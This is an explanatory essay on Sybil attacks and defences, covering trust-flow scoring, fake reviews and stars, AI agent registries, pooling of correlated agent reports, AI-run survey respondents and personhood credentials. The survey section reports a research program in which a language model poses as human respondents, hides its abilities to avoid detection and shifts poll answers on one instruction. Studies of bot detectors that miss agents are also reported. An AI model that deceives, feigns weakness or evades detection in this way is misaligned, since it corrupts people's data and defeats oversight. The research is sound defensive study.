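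Suppose you trust Ana and Ben up to 10 each. Ana trusts Mallory up to 3, and Ben trusts her up to 2. Mallory opens 100 accounts, trusts each of them up to 1,000, and has each of them trust all the others up to 1,000. If a site added up incoming trust, every fake account would score 100,000. If it instead measured how much trust can flow from you to each account, each would score 5, because all of that trust has to pass through the links of 3 and 2 to Mallory. Adding a thousand more accounts would not change that score. To raise it, Mallory has to win more trust from Ana, Ben or somebody else whom your trust reaches.

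This protects the size of scores but not their ranking. Suppose instead that Ana trusts Mallory up to 5, Mallory trusts Dee up to 4, and Ben trusts Dee up to 3. Dee scores 7 and Mallory 5. If Mallory stops trusting Dee, Dee falls to 3 and Mallory overtakes her. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as Sybil-proof in value but not in rank. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) calls it Sybil-proof in both senses, but only because no fake account can outscore its owner.

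PathRank, which ranks accounts by the length of the shortest chain of trust from you, passes both tests. None of Mallory's accounts can be closer to you than she is. She also can't lengthen the shortest chain to anyone closer than she is, because that chain doesn't run through her. But PathRank ignores how many chains lead to an account, so one supporter can count for as much as a hundred.

Maximum flow is also weak when each account can use its score separately. Mallory's hundred accounts have scores of 5 each, or 500 in total. If members of a file-sharing network do as much work for each account as its score allows, she could receive 500 units of work after contributing 5. Stannat and colleagues point out that the ratio of work received to work contributed grows without limit as she adds accounts.

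Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, close this gap for AI agents that pay strangers. Each payment needs a route of trust links with enough unused capacity, and it reserves that capacity until the payer reports back. Good or neutral feedback releases the capacity, while bad feedback uses it up permanently. Mallory's accounts could take at most 5 in total, unless honest agents extended more trust. In tests on a network built from 2026 Ethereum transactions, the money at risk stayed within the limit even against 10,000 Sybils.

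Reserving capacity creates a new way to smear honest agents. A malicious buyer could send payments through their links and complain every time, until the links were useless. To limit this, AgentValve lets a buyer gain capacity only by paying an honest provider and leaving good feedback. If routes have at most four links, each dollar she pays this way can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents.

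As Douceur's argument suggests, the design also needs a trusted authority, here a set of accounts that everyone accepts as honest and from which trust can spread. New providers can pay one of these accounts for their first link, which turns Friedman and Resnick's dues into a fee.

### Fake reviews and purchased stars

Hotel reviews provide evidence that businesses both inflate their own ratings and smear their competitors. *Promotional Reviews* (2014), by the economists Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier, compared TripAdvisor, where anyone could post a review, with Expedia, where only people who had booked a room through the site could. Small independent hotels, whose owners had the most to gain from faking reviews, had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, while neighbouring hotels had a larger share of bad reviews on TripAdvisor. Differences in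 hotel quality alone should have affected reviews on both sites in much the same way.

Requiring a purchase makes fake reviews harder to post but doesn't eliminate them. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The recruits bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller then refunded them. The reviews came from real people who had made real purchases, so a check for extra identities would not have caught them. Ratings rose briefly, but after the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

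Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned writing, buying and selling fake reviews, including those generated by AI, and buying fake followers to exaggerate a business's influence. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation. Since April 2025, British law has required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes, and the regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

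Fines of that size can deter sellers far more than the price of an account. If a seller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $50,000 for a fake review, the expected fine is $50, hundreds of times the 12 cents for phone verification. But fines deter only sellers the regulator can identify and reach.

Open-source software has a similar market. Programmers publish code on GitHub, and users can mark a project with a star, which others read as a sign of quality. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that had done almost nothing except star projects, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. The number of suspected fake stars rose sharply in 2024, and most of them promoted short-lived projects that spread malicious software.

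Some ordinary projects had also bought stars, which helped them attract real stars for less than two months and hurt them afterwards. The count of fake stars may be too high, because real users may star a project together after a news story, or too low, because an AI agent can give each account a varied history and its own schedule.

### Registries for AI agents

AI agents that hire other agents need some way to choose between strangers. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries on blockchains, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, and another stores ratings that anyone can read. Anyone can register an agent. By October 2026, blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities, according to Zhang and colleagues.

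Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
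| Rated agents left with no ratings if flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's average above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

As on Moltbook, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are active. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new account. Reviewers don't have to show that they have dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that most payments to agents use.

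Low prices and short records make inflation easy. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the maximum is 100, the number of top ratings needed to raise its average to 90 is

k = n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90)

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 needs 20 more, which cost about 5 cents on Base. The typical agent needs only one more rating. Its payments on Base came to about $0.70, 259 times the cost of the manipulation.

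Smearing an agent is just as easy, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this, since an attacker would then need about as many ratings as everyone else combined. But the median gives little protection to the typical agent, which has only a few ratings.

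To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. Strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange can also share a source, so a shared source is evidence of coordination but not proof. The largest flagged groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which supports the suspicion.

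On Ethereum, flagged ratings raised the typical affected agent's score by 11 points, among agents that also had other ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered it by about 9 points. Smearing could explain the lower scores, but so could software that posts middling scores for every agent.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a different kind of score, AgentRank-UC, which combines how often other agents choose an agent with how well its work turns out. Agents that hire others would submit signed totals of their calls, successes and costs, and a marketplace would audit 1% to 5% of these reports. To discourage whitewashing, a new identity would start with little influence and gain more over time, unless it put up a deposit or proved what software it was running.

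Audits this rare need heavy penalties to deter cheating. If a false report has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain, and at 1% it has to be more than 99 times. The proposed penalties reduce an agent's influence or suspend it, so a cheat can lose no more than its identity is worth. The audits therefore depend on the slow start, which determines how much a cheat has to rebuild under a new name.

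### Anduin

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) infers trust from payments instead of ratings. Its data come from x402, a system that lets a program pay for an online service as part of an ordinary web request. Most of these payments use USDC, a digital dollar issued by Circle, where the researchers work. Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, they recorded 66,073,201 payments on 16 blockchains from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

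Anduin ranks providers separately for each buyer. It starts with the providers you already pay, finds other buyers who pay them too, and then looks at where else those buyers spend money. This gives a chain from you to a known provider, on to another buyer and finally to a candidate. Suppose you have paid a translation service $4. Bea has paid it $8 and has also paid $8 to a candidate, while Carl has paid $1 to each. The three rating rules score the candidate differently:

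- The flow rule takes the maximum flow from you. Only $4 can leave your account, so the score is 4.
- The sum rule calculates a flow for each of the other buyers and adds the results. Bea contributes 4 and Carl 1, so the score is 5.
- The amplified rule multiplies your $4 by the number of buyers who connect the service to the candidate, here two, and lets them share the total of 8. Bea can use all of it, so the score is 8.

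To raise her own service's score for you, Mallory must have her fake accounts pay providers you already use, and she doesn't get that money back. Payments from those accounts to her own service cost her only the transaction fees, but Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three rules her score can't exceed what she has paid your providers, however many accounts she opens. Under the flow rule, it also can't exceed what you have spent.

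They tested the rules on data from the 90 days up to 21 June 2026. Of 136,646 buyers, 813 made their next payment within 30 days to a provider they had not paid before and that already had at least two customers. For each of the 813, they checked whether each rule had ranked the chosen provider first among all the candidates, which numbered about 381 on average. They then added a fake provider and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to rank it first, or in the top 25, on all 813 lists. The comparison includes a simple popularity ranking and *collaborative filtering*, the standard method, which counts how many of a candidate's customers have also paid a provider you have paid.

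| Rule | Ranked the chosen provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rule predicted choices almost as well as the standard method and was about 23 times as expensive to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in total. The flow rule predicted choices poorly because it often gave several candidates the same score. The popularity ranking looks secure at first place only because an attacker would have to pay 12.8 million transaction fees to overtake one extremely popular provider.

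The protection is much weaker against attackers with smaller aims. Reaching the top 25 costs 11 times as much as under the standard method, instead of 23 times. An attacker targeting only the biggest buyer, who spent $12,612, could take first place on that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of that spending, compared with $1.86 under collaborative filtering. The 20% figure is therefore the cost of winning over the whole group, not a minimum for each buyer.

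The proof also assumes that Mallory owns none of the providers you already pay. If she owns one, her fake buyers can pay it and she gets the money back, so the attack costs her only the fees. She could become one of your providers by running a cheap, decent service for a few weeks. Even if she owns none of them, her payments to honest providers may buy things she can use, such as data or computing, which would lower the attack's net cost.

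Payments also don't show whether the buyer was satisfied, so the test counts a prediction as correct if the buyer paid the provider, even if the work was bad. Those 813 buyers are only 0.6% of the total, because most didn't pay anyone again in the following month. Newcomers are still at a disadvantage, because a buyer with no history gets no ranking, and a new provider gets no score for a given buyer until it is paid by someone who shares a provider with that buyer.

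Because Anduin has no negative ratings, Mallory can lower a rival's ranking only by raising her own services above it.

### Deposits and purchases in place of identity

Anduin and rules that let only customers post reviews both charge for influence instead of checking identity. The charge differs between sellers who inflate their own ratings and rivals who smear them. Suppose a site takes a 10% commission and accepts reviews only from buyers. A seller can buy her own $20 item through an extra account and get $18 back, so each five-star review costs her $2 plus any postage. A rival who wants to leave her a bad review pays the full $20, and the seller receives $18 of it.

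Proof of payment does little to stop owners from inflating ratings when fees are tiny. Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 require each rating to refer to a real payment or task. The average x402 payment costs about $0.017 in fees, so an owner who paid her own agent one cent through a second account could add a rating on Base for about two cents, compared with a quarter of a cent without the payment. Weighting ratings by the amount paid wouldn't help much, because the owner gets the whole amount back. Anduin avoids this problem by counting only money that reaches providers the buyer already uses.

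Deposits work better against whitewashing, since a seller who abandons a name with complaints against it loses the deposit. The deposit has to exceed what the seller could gain by cheating all current buyers at once. An agent with 200 unfinished orders at $1 each could take $200 and disappear, so a $50 deposit wouldn't deter it. A site could raise the required deposit as orders accumulate, or limit the value of unfinished orders to the size of the deposit.

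Somebody also has to decide when a seller forfeits the deposit. Friedman and Resnick note that an entry fee needs no such judge, which matters online, where people often distrust central authorities. Judging is also expensive for small payments. Ramji and colleagues found that services holding a payment until an evaluator approves the work can have minimum charges of about $1, or 100 times the median x402 payment. AgentValve's checks are cheaper, at $0.04 to $0.21 per payment, but even $0.04 is four times the median. A buyer making one-cent purchases may do better to try a provider once and stop paying if the work is bad.

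## Poll answers and agent reports as evidence

People treat some counts as evidence about the world. A campaign uses a poll to predict how people will vote, and shoppers use reviews to judge products. If a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, a majority of eleven such sources judging independently is right about 92% of the time, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. If ten of the eleven copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

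Checking that the eleven are different people doesn't solve this. Ana and Ben each deserve a vote even if their agents run on the same AI model, but if both agents read the same news story, their two reports provide little more evidence than one. Conversely, a firm that examines two unrelated sets of accounts can provide two pieces of evidence under one name.

An honest system can therefore mislead itself. If a user asks an AI system whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt, the system might start ten agents that all find the same credit report and answer yes. If the system treats these answers as ten independent opinions, it will be nearly certain based on one document.

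### Reports that add no information

Marc Bara defines such redundant reports in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. Write Θ for the unknown fact, R for the reports a system already has and Z for a new one. Z is an *epistemic Sybil* if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z would reduce uncertainty about Θ, on average, for someone who already knows R. If it is zero, reading Z doesn't change what a perfect reasoner who has read R believes about Θ. The definition depends on R, but not on who sent Z or how it is worded. A summary of the credit report adds nothing for a system that already has the whole report, but may add a lot for one that doesn't.

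Reports drawn only from one source can't together contain more information about Θ than the source does. But counting them all as a single report can also be a mistake, because a second reading may catch something the first missed or misread.

Bara proves that the reports alone can't establish whether they have a common origin, though similar wording is some evidence of copying. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and two sources that are each right 70% of the time both report yes. If the second report is a copy of the first, the chance that the answer is yes is 70%. If the reports are independent, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. Given only the reports, a system has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The best compromise, about 77%, is off by about 7 percentage points either way.

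### Thirty-two readings of one memo

To see how much this matters in practice, Bara made more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read memos about invented companies, so it couldn't know the answers from its training. Each memo gave one division's revenue, a second division's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth since an earlier quarter. The model had to work out the total. The figures in each memo added up to the company's true revenue plus a random error.

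A program then pooled the model's estimates into one figure with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The simplest pooling rule treated every estimate as independent. These are its results for 300 companies:

| Readings | Separate memos | Intervals containing the true revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94.0% |
| 16 | 1 | 40.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 16 | 16 | 92.7% |

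The average company had a revenue of about 500. As the number of readings of one memo rose from 1 to 32, the rule's stated uncertainty fell from about 66 to 15, while its typical error rose from about 63 to 84. The error rose because the rule's starting estimate was based on companies in general, and each additional reading reduced the weight given to that estimate. When 16 readings came from 16 different memos, the rule's assumption of independence was correct and the overconfidence almost disappeared.

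A second pooling rule accounted for which readings shared a memo, but assumed that the model's mistakes were independent from one reading to the next. Its intervals contained the true revenue 85% to 94% of the time, still short of 95%. The model tended to misread a given memo the same way each time, and the correlation between these mistakes was 0.719. A third rule allowed for this correlation, and its intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% to 95.3% of the time.

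In Bara's model, m readings of one source are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

reports from separate sources, where ρ is the correlation between the total errors of two readings. Combining the memo's own error with the shared misreadings gives a ρ of about 0.81 here, so 32 readings were worth about 1.2 separate reports. Starting more copies of the model would have added almost nothing, and rewording the instructions can't remove a mistake that every copy makes. The figure of 0.719 comes from one small model and one kind of memo. The experiment did not include agents built on different models, which may share fewer mistakes.

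Grouping reports by similarity, as some methods do with near-copies of ballot options, did not reliably show which reports came from the same source. Bara took four readings from either one memo or four, then gave their explanations similar or different wording without changing the estimates. A program that groups similar texts found 1.4 more groups on average when the wording differed, but only 0.04 more when the readings came from four memos instead of one. At every similarity threshold, the program either merged readings of different memos or separated readings of the same memo at least 84.6% of the time. The wording came from fixed templates designed to mislead the program, so it might make fewer errors on ordinary reports.

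### Keeping track of sources

A system that pools reports should therefore record which documents or observations each report relies on. It can then combine the reports from each source, allowing for shared mistakes, before it combines the results across sources.

Records of agents' sources can't fully establish that their reports are independent. If independent reports get more weight, an agent gains by hiding that it used the same source as another agent. Sources that look separate may share a hidden origin, as when two news stories are based on one press release. A manipulator can also invent a source.

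During the 2026 US election campaign, a firm called Wedgewood Polls published invented results. Several poll trackers, including The New York Times, picked them up, and AI platforms used them in answers about 15 races, according to *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* by Innovating for the Public Good (2026). A voter who checked a tracker and then asked a chatbot could have found two reports that agreed because both relied on the same invented results. The tracker FiftyPlusOne exposed the firm by examining its raw data, and Wedgewood confessed on 20 October.

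Pollsters can also mislead themselves by asking a language model to answer as thousands of invented people. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that such samples tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Simulating more people narrows the calculated margin of error without adding any real person's opinion.

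### An AI that takes surveys

A poll of 1,600 people can represent a whole country if each answer is a separate observation. Many online polls draw on opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up and earn a small reward for each survey, so a person with several accounts can earn several rewards for the same survey. People did this before AI agents could. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell worker accounts for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

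Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes surveys as an invented person. It assigns the person an age, an income, an education and a political party, then gives a language model each question along with the person's earlier answers. The program also moves the mouse as a human would and types the answers one key at a time, with typos.

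The program answered 20 attention checks, questions that any careful person should get right, 300 times each, and failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. The full study covered 43,800 answers. The program also hid abilities that would have given it away, refusing 97.7% of requests that are easy for AI and hard for most people, such as writing Fortran code. A typical survey cost about five cents to complete and might pay $1.50.

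Adding one instruction biased the answers. Without it, 38% of the invented people preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. That share rose to 97% with an instruction to favour the Republicans and fell to 1% with an instruction to favour the Democrats. Their stated party affiliation hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the balance of parties in the sample would not have noticed the bias.

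Westwood then calculated how many such answers would have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, and between 10 and 52 added answers would have been enough. In a poll of that size, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it, at a cost of 85 cents if each answer costs five cents.

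A lead that small doesn't reliably show who is ahead, since the margin of error on each candidate's share is about 2.5 points. An attacker would have needed 55 to 97 fake answers to push the new leader beyond the margin of error.

The calculation also assumes that the fakes are already in the sample. Westwood notes that an attacker would have to open accounts and hope the panel selected them. To get 17 fakes alongside 1,600 genuine respondents from a panel of 100,000, she would need about 1,060 accounts if everyone were equally likely to take part. If only one genuine member in ten answers an invitation and the fake accounts always do, she would need about 106. Verifying those with British phone numbers would cost $10.60, plus the cost of giving each account a believable history.

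Most of the trials also did not test the whole program. To save time, Westwood sent the questions directly to the language model and demonstrated the full process separately on a real survey site. The study is strong evidence that question-based checks no longer keep AI out, but it does not measure how long an AI-run account would last on a panel that monitors its members.

### How many agents are in real panels

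In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings about AI in surveys confuse three things: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that maintain panel accounts on their own. Westwood's program needed a person to give it the link. Panels such as Prolific also track each account's history, device and behaviour across surveys, and a program that passes one survey hasn't been tested against that tracking.

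They also object that Westwood withheld the code. He published all of it except the scripts that submit answers to the survey site. One member of their team works for Prolific and another used to advise it. PNAS, which published Westwood's study, rejected their reply in May 2026.

Prolific tested its own detection tool, which caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* With samples of this size, the true rate of either error could still be as high as about 2.4%. Prolific used four commercial agents and one it had built, so the test doesn't show how the tool would handle an outsider's agent designed to evade it. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to join the study, points out that nobody outside the company can verify the results because Prolific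 hasn't given researchers access to the tool.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, used the tool on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor, like those of older scripted bots, whereas AI agents the team ran for comparison outperformed people on nearly every measure. This suggests that few capable agents took part. However, the study would have counted any capable agent the tool missed as a person.

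Other measurements disagree:

- Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, developed tests that separated AI agents from people whose identity they had verified. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the gap may be due to people paying less attention at home than in front of a researcher.
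- CloudResearch, a company that supplies survey respondents, reports that it has detected its first fully autonomous agents, in less than 0.1% of its traffic. Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, adds that most were crude but a few were sophisticated. The figure can't include agents that the company failed to detect.
- Another research team had suggested that unusual response times in its Prolific data came from bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the team accepted a critic's demonstration that this evidence was insufficient.

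One reason for these figures is that running an agent has taken money and technical effort while surveys pay little, but this may not last. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Three ran on the team's own computer with freely available software, so each extra survey cost only electricity. The others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey.

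No single check caught every agent, though each agent failed at least one. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors by their behaviour, flagged two agents every time and never flagged three others. Cloudflare's bot detection caught none. Written answers separated agents from people best, and the free agents' answers were the least human. The researchers compared each agent's average answers with those of 3,242 people, so the result doesn't show that a pollster could identify a single fake respondent from its writing. They also didn't try to train the agents to evade detection.

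### Screening respondents or choosing them

Pollsters can try to remove bad respondents afterwards, but this can remove the wrong people. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. Trap questions asked about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10% claimed to have done. A commercial service tested respondents with a few short questions and checked their devices. The third method asked for a name and address and kept only respondents it could match to a list of registered voters. To measure the result, Mercer counted people who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions, which hardly any honest person would do:

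| Method | Respondents removed | "Yes" to 10 or more questions among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| Commercial service | 48% | 2% |
| Matching to voter list | 64% | 12% |

Asking respondents to identify themselves made the sample worse. The half who refused to give their details were more honest, as only 3% of them said "yes" to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give them. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else. Trap questions worked well here, but they catch people who click carelessly, and Westwood's program never claimed to have done anything impossible.

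Pollsters can avoid the problem by choosing the respondents themselves, for example by writing to randomly selected home addresses. An attacker with a thousand email accounts gains nothing, because the invitations go to homes. Mercer considers polls recruited offline at random generally immune to bogus respondents, although they have other difficulties. The address list serves as the trusted authority that Douceur thought large networks needed. A recipient could still let an AI agent answer for her, but that would add only one unreliable answer to the poll.

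## Checking that each identity is a different person

A pollster can choose which addresses to write to, but most votes, giveaways and review sites accept anyone who takes part. If they count people, they need evidence that no two names belong to the same person. Many tests that companies describe as proof of humanity don't provide that evidence.

### Presence, uniqueness and continuity

A check on an account can establish *presence* (a human is there), *uniqueness* (the system has not already counted this human), or *continuity* (this is the same human as last time).

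| What it establishes | Typical check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | CAPTCHA, turning your head on camera | one person passing for many accounts in turn |
| Uniqueness | comparing a newcomer with everyone already enrolled | a person who enrols once and sells the result |
| Continuity | password, face unlock on a phone | one person opening many accounts, each with its own password |

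Rules that count people work only if each identity belongs to a different person. In October 2026 X, the social network, announced that it may ask accounts with automated-looking activity to complete a "quick liveness check", according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Such a check shows that a person is present, as a CAPTCHA is meant to. It is a real obstacle to an operator with 10,000 accounts and no staff, but unless X also compares faces across accounts, one person could pass it for 20 accounts.

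Conitzer tried to design a test that a person could easily pass once but would find hard to pass again. His early versions were memory tests, meant to make people who retook the test confuse it with their first attempt. According to Conitzer and Yokoo, the results with real people were far too unreliable for practical use. A uniqueness check therefore has to compare each newcomer with a record of something that is hard for one person to get twice.

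### Documents, bodies, friends and deposits

According to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), such a record can contain identity documents, biometrics (body measurements, such as iris or fingerprint scans) and statements from other people. The usual alternative is to require a deposit.

Using official documents to check identity costs little because governments have already checked who the holders are. A modern passport has a chip with digitally signed data, so a phone can confirm that the passport is genuine. Many other cards, including most American driving licences, have no such chip, and a site that accepts photographs of them is vulnerable to AI forgeries. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, and someone with two citizenships can have two passports.

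Almost everyone has an iris or a fingerprint, so biometrics exclude fewer people in principle, but people still have to reach a scanner, and injury or illness can make a scan fail. Scan accuracy can also differ between demographic groups. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a scanner has a hidden way to leak data, and people can't replace an iris after a leak as they could a password.

Vouching is better evidence that a person exists than that she has not already registered. Ana's colleagues might vouch for one account and her choir for another, and neither group would be lying.

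A deposit does not show that each identity is a different person. The Something Awful forum charged a one-time $10 fee that users lost if the forum banned them. Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* that the hardest part of returning after a ban was getting a new credit card. He accepts that deposits work in many settings, but says they do not work when the aim is to give something to everyone, including people who cannot pay, or to stop one rich participant from outvoting many poor ones.

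| Evidence | Cost to an honest user | Typical error | Privacy | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | low if she has one | two passports for one person, state forgeries | reveals legal identity unless something hides it | people without papers |
| Biometrics | a visit to a scanner | wrongly matching two people, or missing a repeat visitor | permanent bodily data | people far from a scanner or with injuries |
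| Social links | her contacts' time | one person vouched for in two circles | reveals who knows whom | newcomers, isolated people |
| Deposits | interest, and the risk of losing the money | one rich person with many names | little to reveal | people without savings |

### False matches among millions

A phone that unlocks by face compares you with one stored face. If it wrongly accepts one stranger in a million, that is good enough for most purposes. A uniqueness check has to compare each newcomer with everyone who has enrolled, so small error rates add up. If each comparison wrongly reports a match with probability f, and N people have enrolled, a newcomer's chance of being wrongly refused is

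1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

assuming that the errors are independent. When the result is small, it is close to f × N.

| False-match rate f | 1 million enrolled | 18 million enrolled | 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1.8% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.0018% | 0.1% |

The number of people wrongly refused grows with the square of the population. It is about f × N²/2, where f is the chance that a comparison of two different people produces a false match and N is the number of people enrolled. If f is one in a trillion, enrolling 18 million people produces about 160 false matches, and enrolling a billion produces about 500,000.

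One way to reduce false matches is to require two body parts to match. If each eye gives a false match one time in a million, and the errors are independent, both eyes match wrongly only one time in a trillion. But a cheat who has already enrolled can then get another identity if the scanner fails to recognise either eye. If it fails to recognise a previously enrolled eye 1% of the time, a single-eye check misses her on 1% of visits and a two-eye check on about 2%. With the two-eye check, she would need about 50 visits for each extra identity, which is slow but possible. These rates also cover only accidental errors, and Adler and colleagues point out that a published false-match rate does not account for deliberate spoofing, such as with a replica of an eye.

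Someone the system wrongly rejects as already enrolled has no simple way to prove otherwise, because the scan result is the evidence against them. An issuer can reduce this problem by accepting a different kind of evidence on appeal, such as a passport.

### How a personhood credential works

Showing a passport to a website would reveal far more than the site needs to know. A *personhood credential* is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has received only one such proof from the issuer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a limit of one basic credential per person as a foundational defence against Sybils. It notes that the usual substitutes, phone and card numbers, depend on identity checks that are hard to scale.

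The version below combines the accounts that Adler and colleagues and Buterin give.

1. Ana enrols once. She shows the issuer her passport or looks into a scanner, and the issuer checks that it has no earlier record of her.
2. Her phone picks a secret number s and computes H(s), a *hash* of it. Computing a hash is easy, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the secret. The issuer adds H(s) to a public list of valid credentials. It records that somebody has enrolled with Ana's passport, but not which entry on the list is hers.
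3. When Ana joins a forum, her phone computes H(s, forum), a hash of the secret together with the forum's name. This number is her pseudonym there.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the forum that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the pseudonym comes from the same secret as some entry on the issuer's list. The forum doesn't learn which entry.
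5. The forum stores the pseudonym. If Ana tries to register again, her phone can produce only the same number, and the forum refuses it.
6. When she joins a shop, her phone computes H(s, shop), which looks unrelated. The forum and the shop can't discover from these numbers that they share a user, even if the issuer helps them.

The operator of a forum with 1,000 pseudonyms therefore knows that 1,000 different credentials are behind the accounts, but not whose they are. The operator can also allow more accounts per person, such as three, and can suspend someone without knowing their name. The design doesn't stop sites from tracking people in other ways, such as through their browsers.

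Hiding the link between Ana and her entry creates a problem when she loses her phone. The issuer can't cancel her old credential, because it doesn't know which one is hers. If it issues another, anyone who pretends to have lost a phone gets a second credential, and so a second vote in every poll. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates. If every credential expires at the end of the month and the issuer never replaces one early, nobody holds two at once, but an honest user may have to wait weeks for a replacement.

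Renewal also has to preserve the pseudonyms. If Ana gets a new secret every month, a forum that suspended her in May won't recognize her in June, so whitewashing becomes possible again. An issuer can prevent this by keeping more information, but users lose some privacy.

### Checking only some of the names

Some mechanisms need far fewer checks than one per participant. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposed collecting the votes or bids first and then asking only certain names to identify themselves. A principal with several names can identify herself under only one of them, since giving the same details twice would expose her. The organiser removes any name that doesn't respond and repeats the process with the rest.

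In a majority vote where A leads B, the organiser has to check one more of A's voters than B has votes. If A leads by 900 to 100 and 101 different people confirm that they voted for A, it doesn't matter whether A's other 799 votes are real. If A leads by 70 to 40 but only 36 people cast those 70 votes, A can't win, because the organiser needs 41 different people to confirm.

Conitzer also worked out a general condition. Take any group of names that could belong to one principal, and ask whether she would have done worse with a single name. If so, the organiser must check at least two names in that group. For a vote that A wins by a margin of m, the reasoning goes as follows:

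- If one person cast m or fewer of A's votes, A would also have won with only her one genuine vote. Such a group needs no check.
- If she cast m + 1 votes, one vote would have produced only a tie. Every group of m + 1 votes for A must therefore contain at least two that the organiser checks.
- The organiser can therefore leave at most m − 1 of A's votes unchecked. With a margin of 800, that is 799, which leaves 101 to check.

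The method also defeats Bob's trick of bidding $80 for each of two items from separate accounts. The auctioneer asks both accounts for identification. Bob can provide it for only one, so the other is removed, and his remaining $80 bid loses to Alice's $100 bid for the pair.

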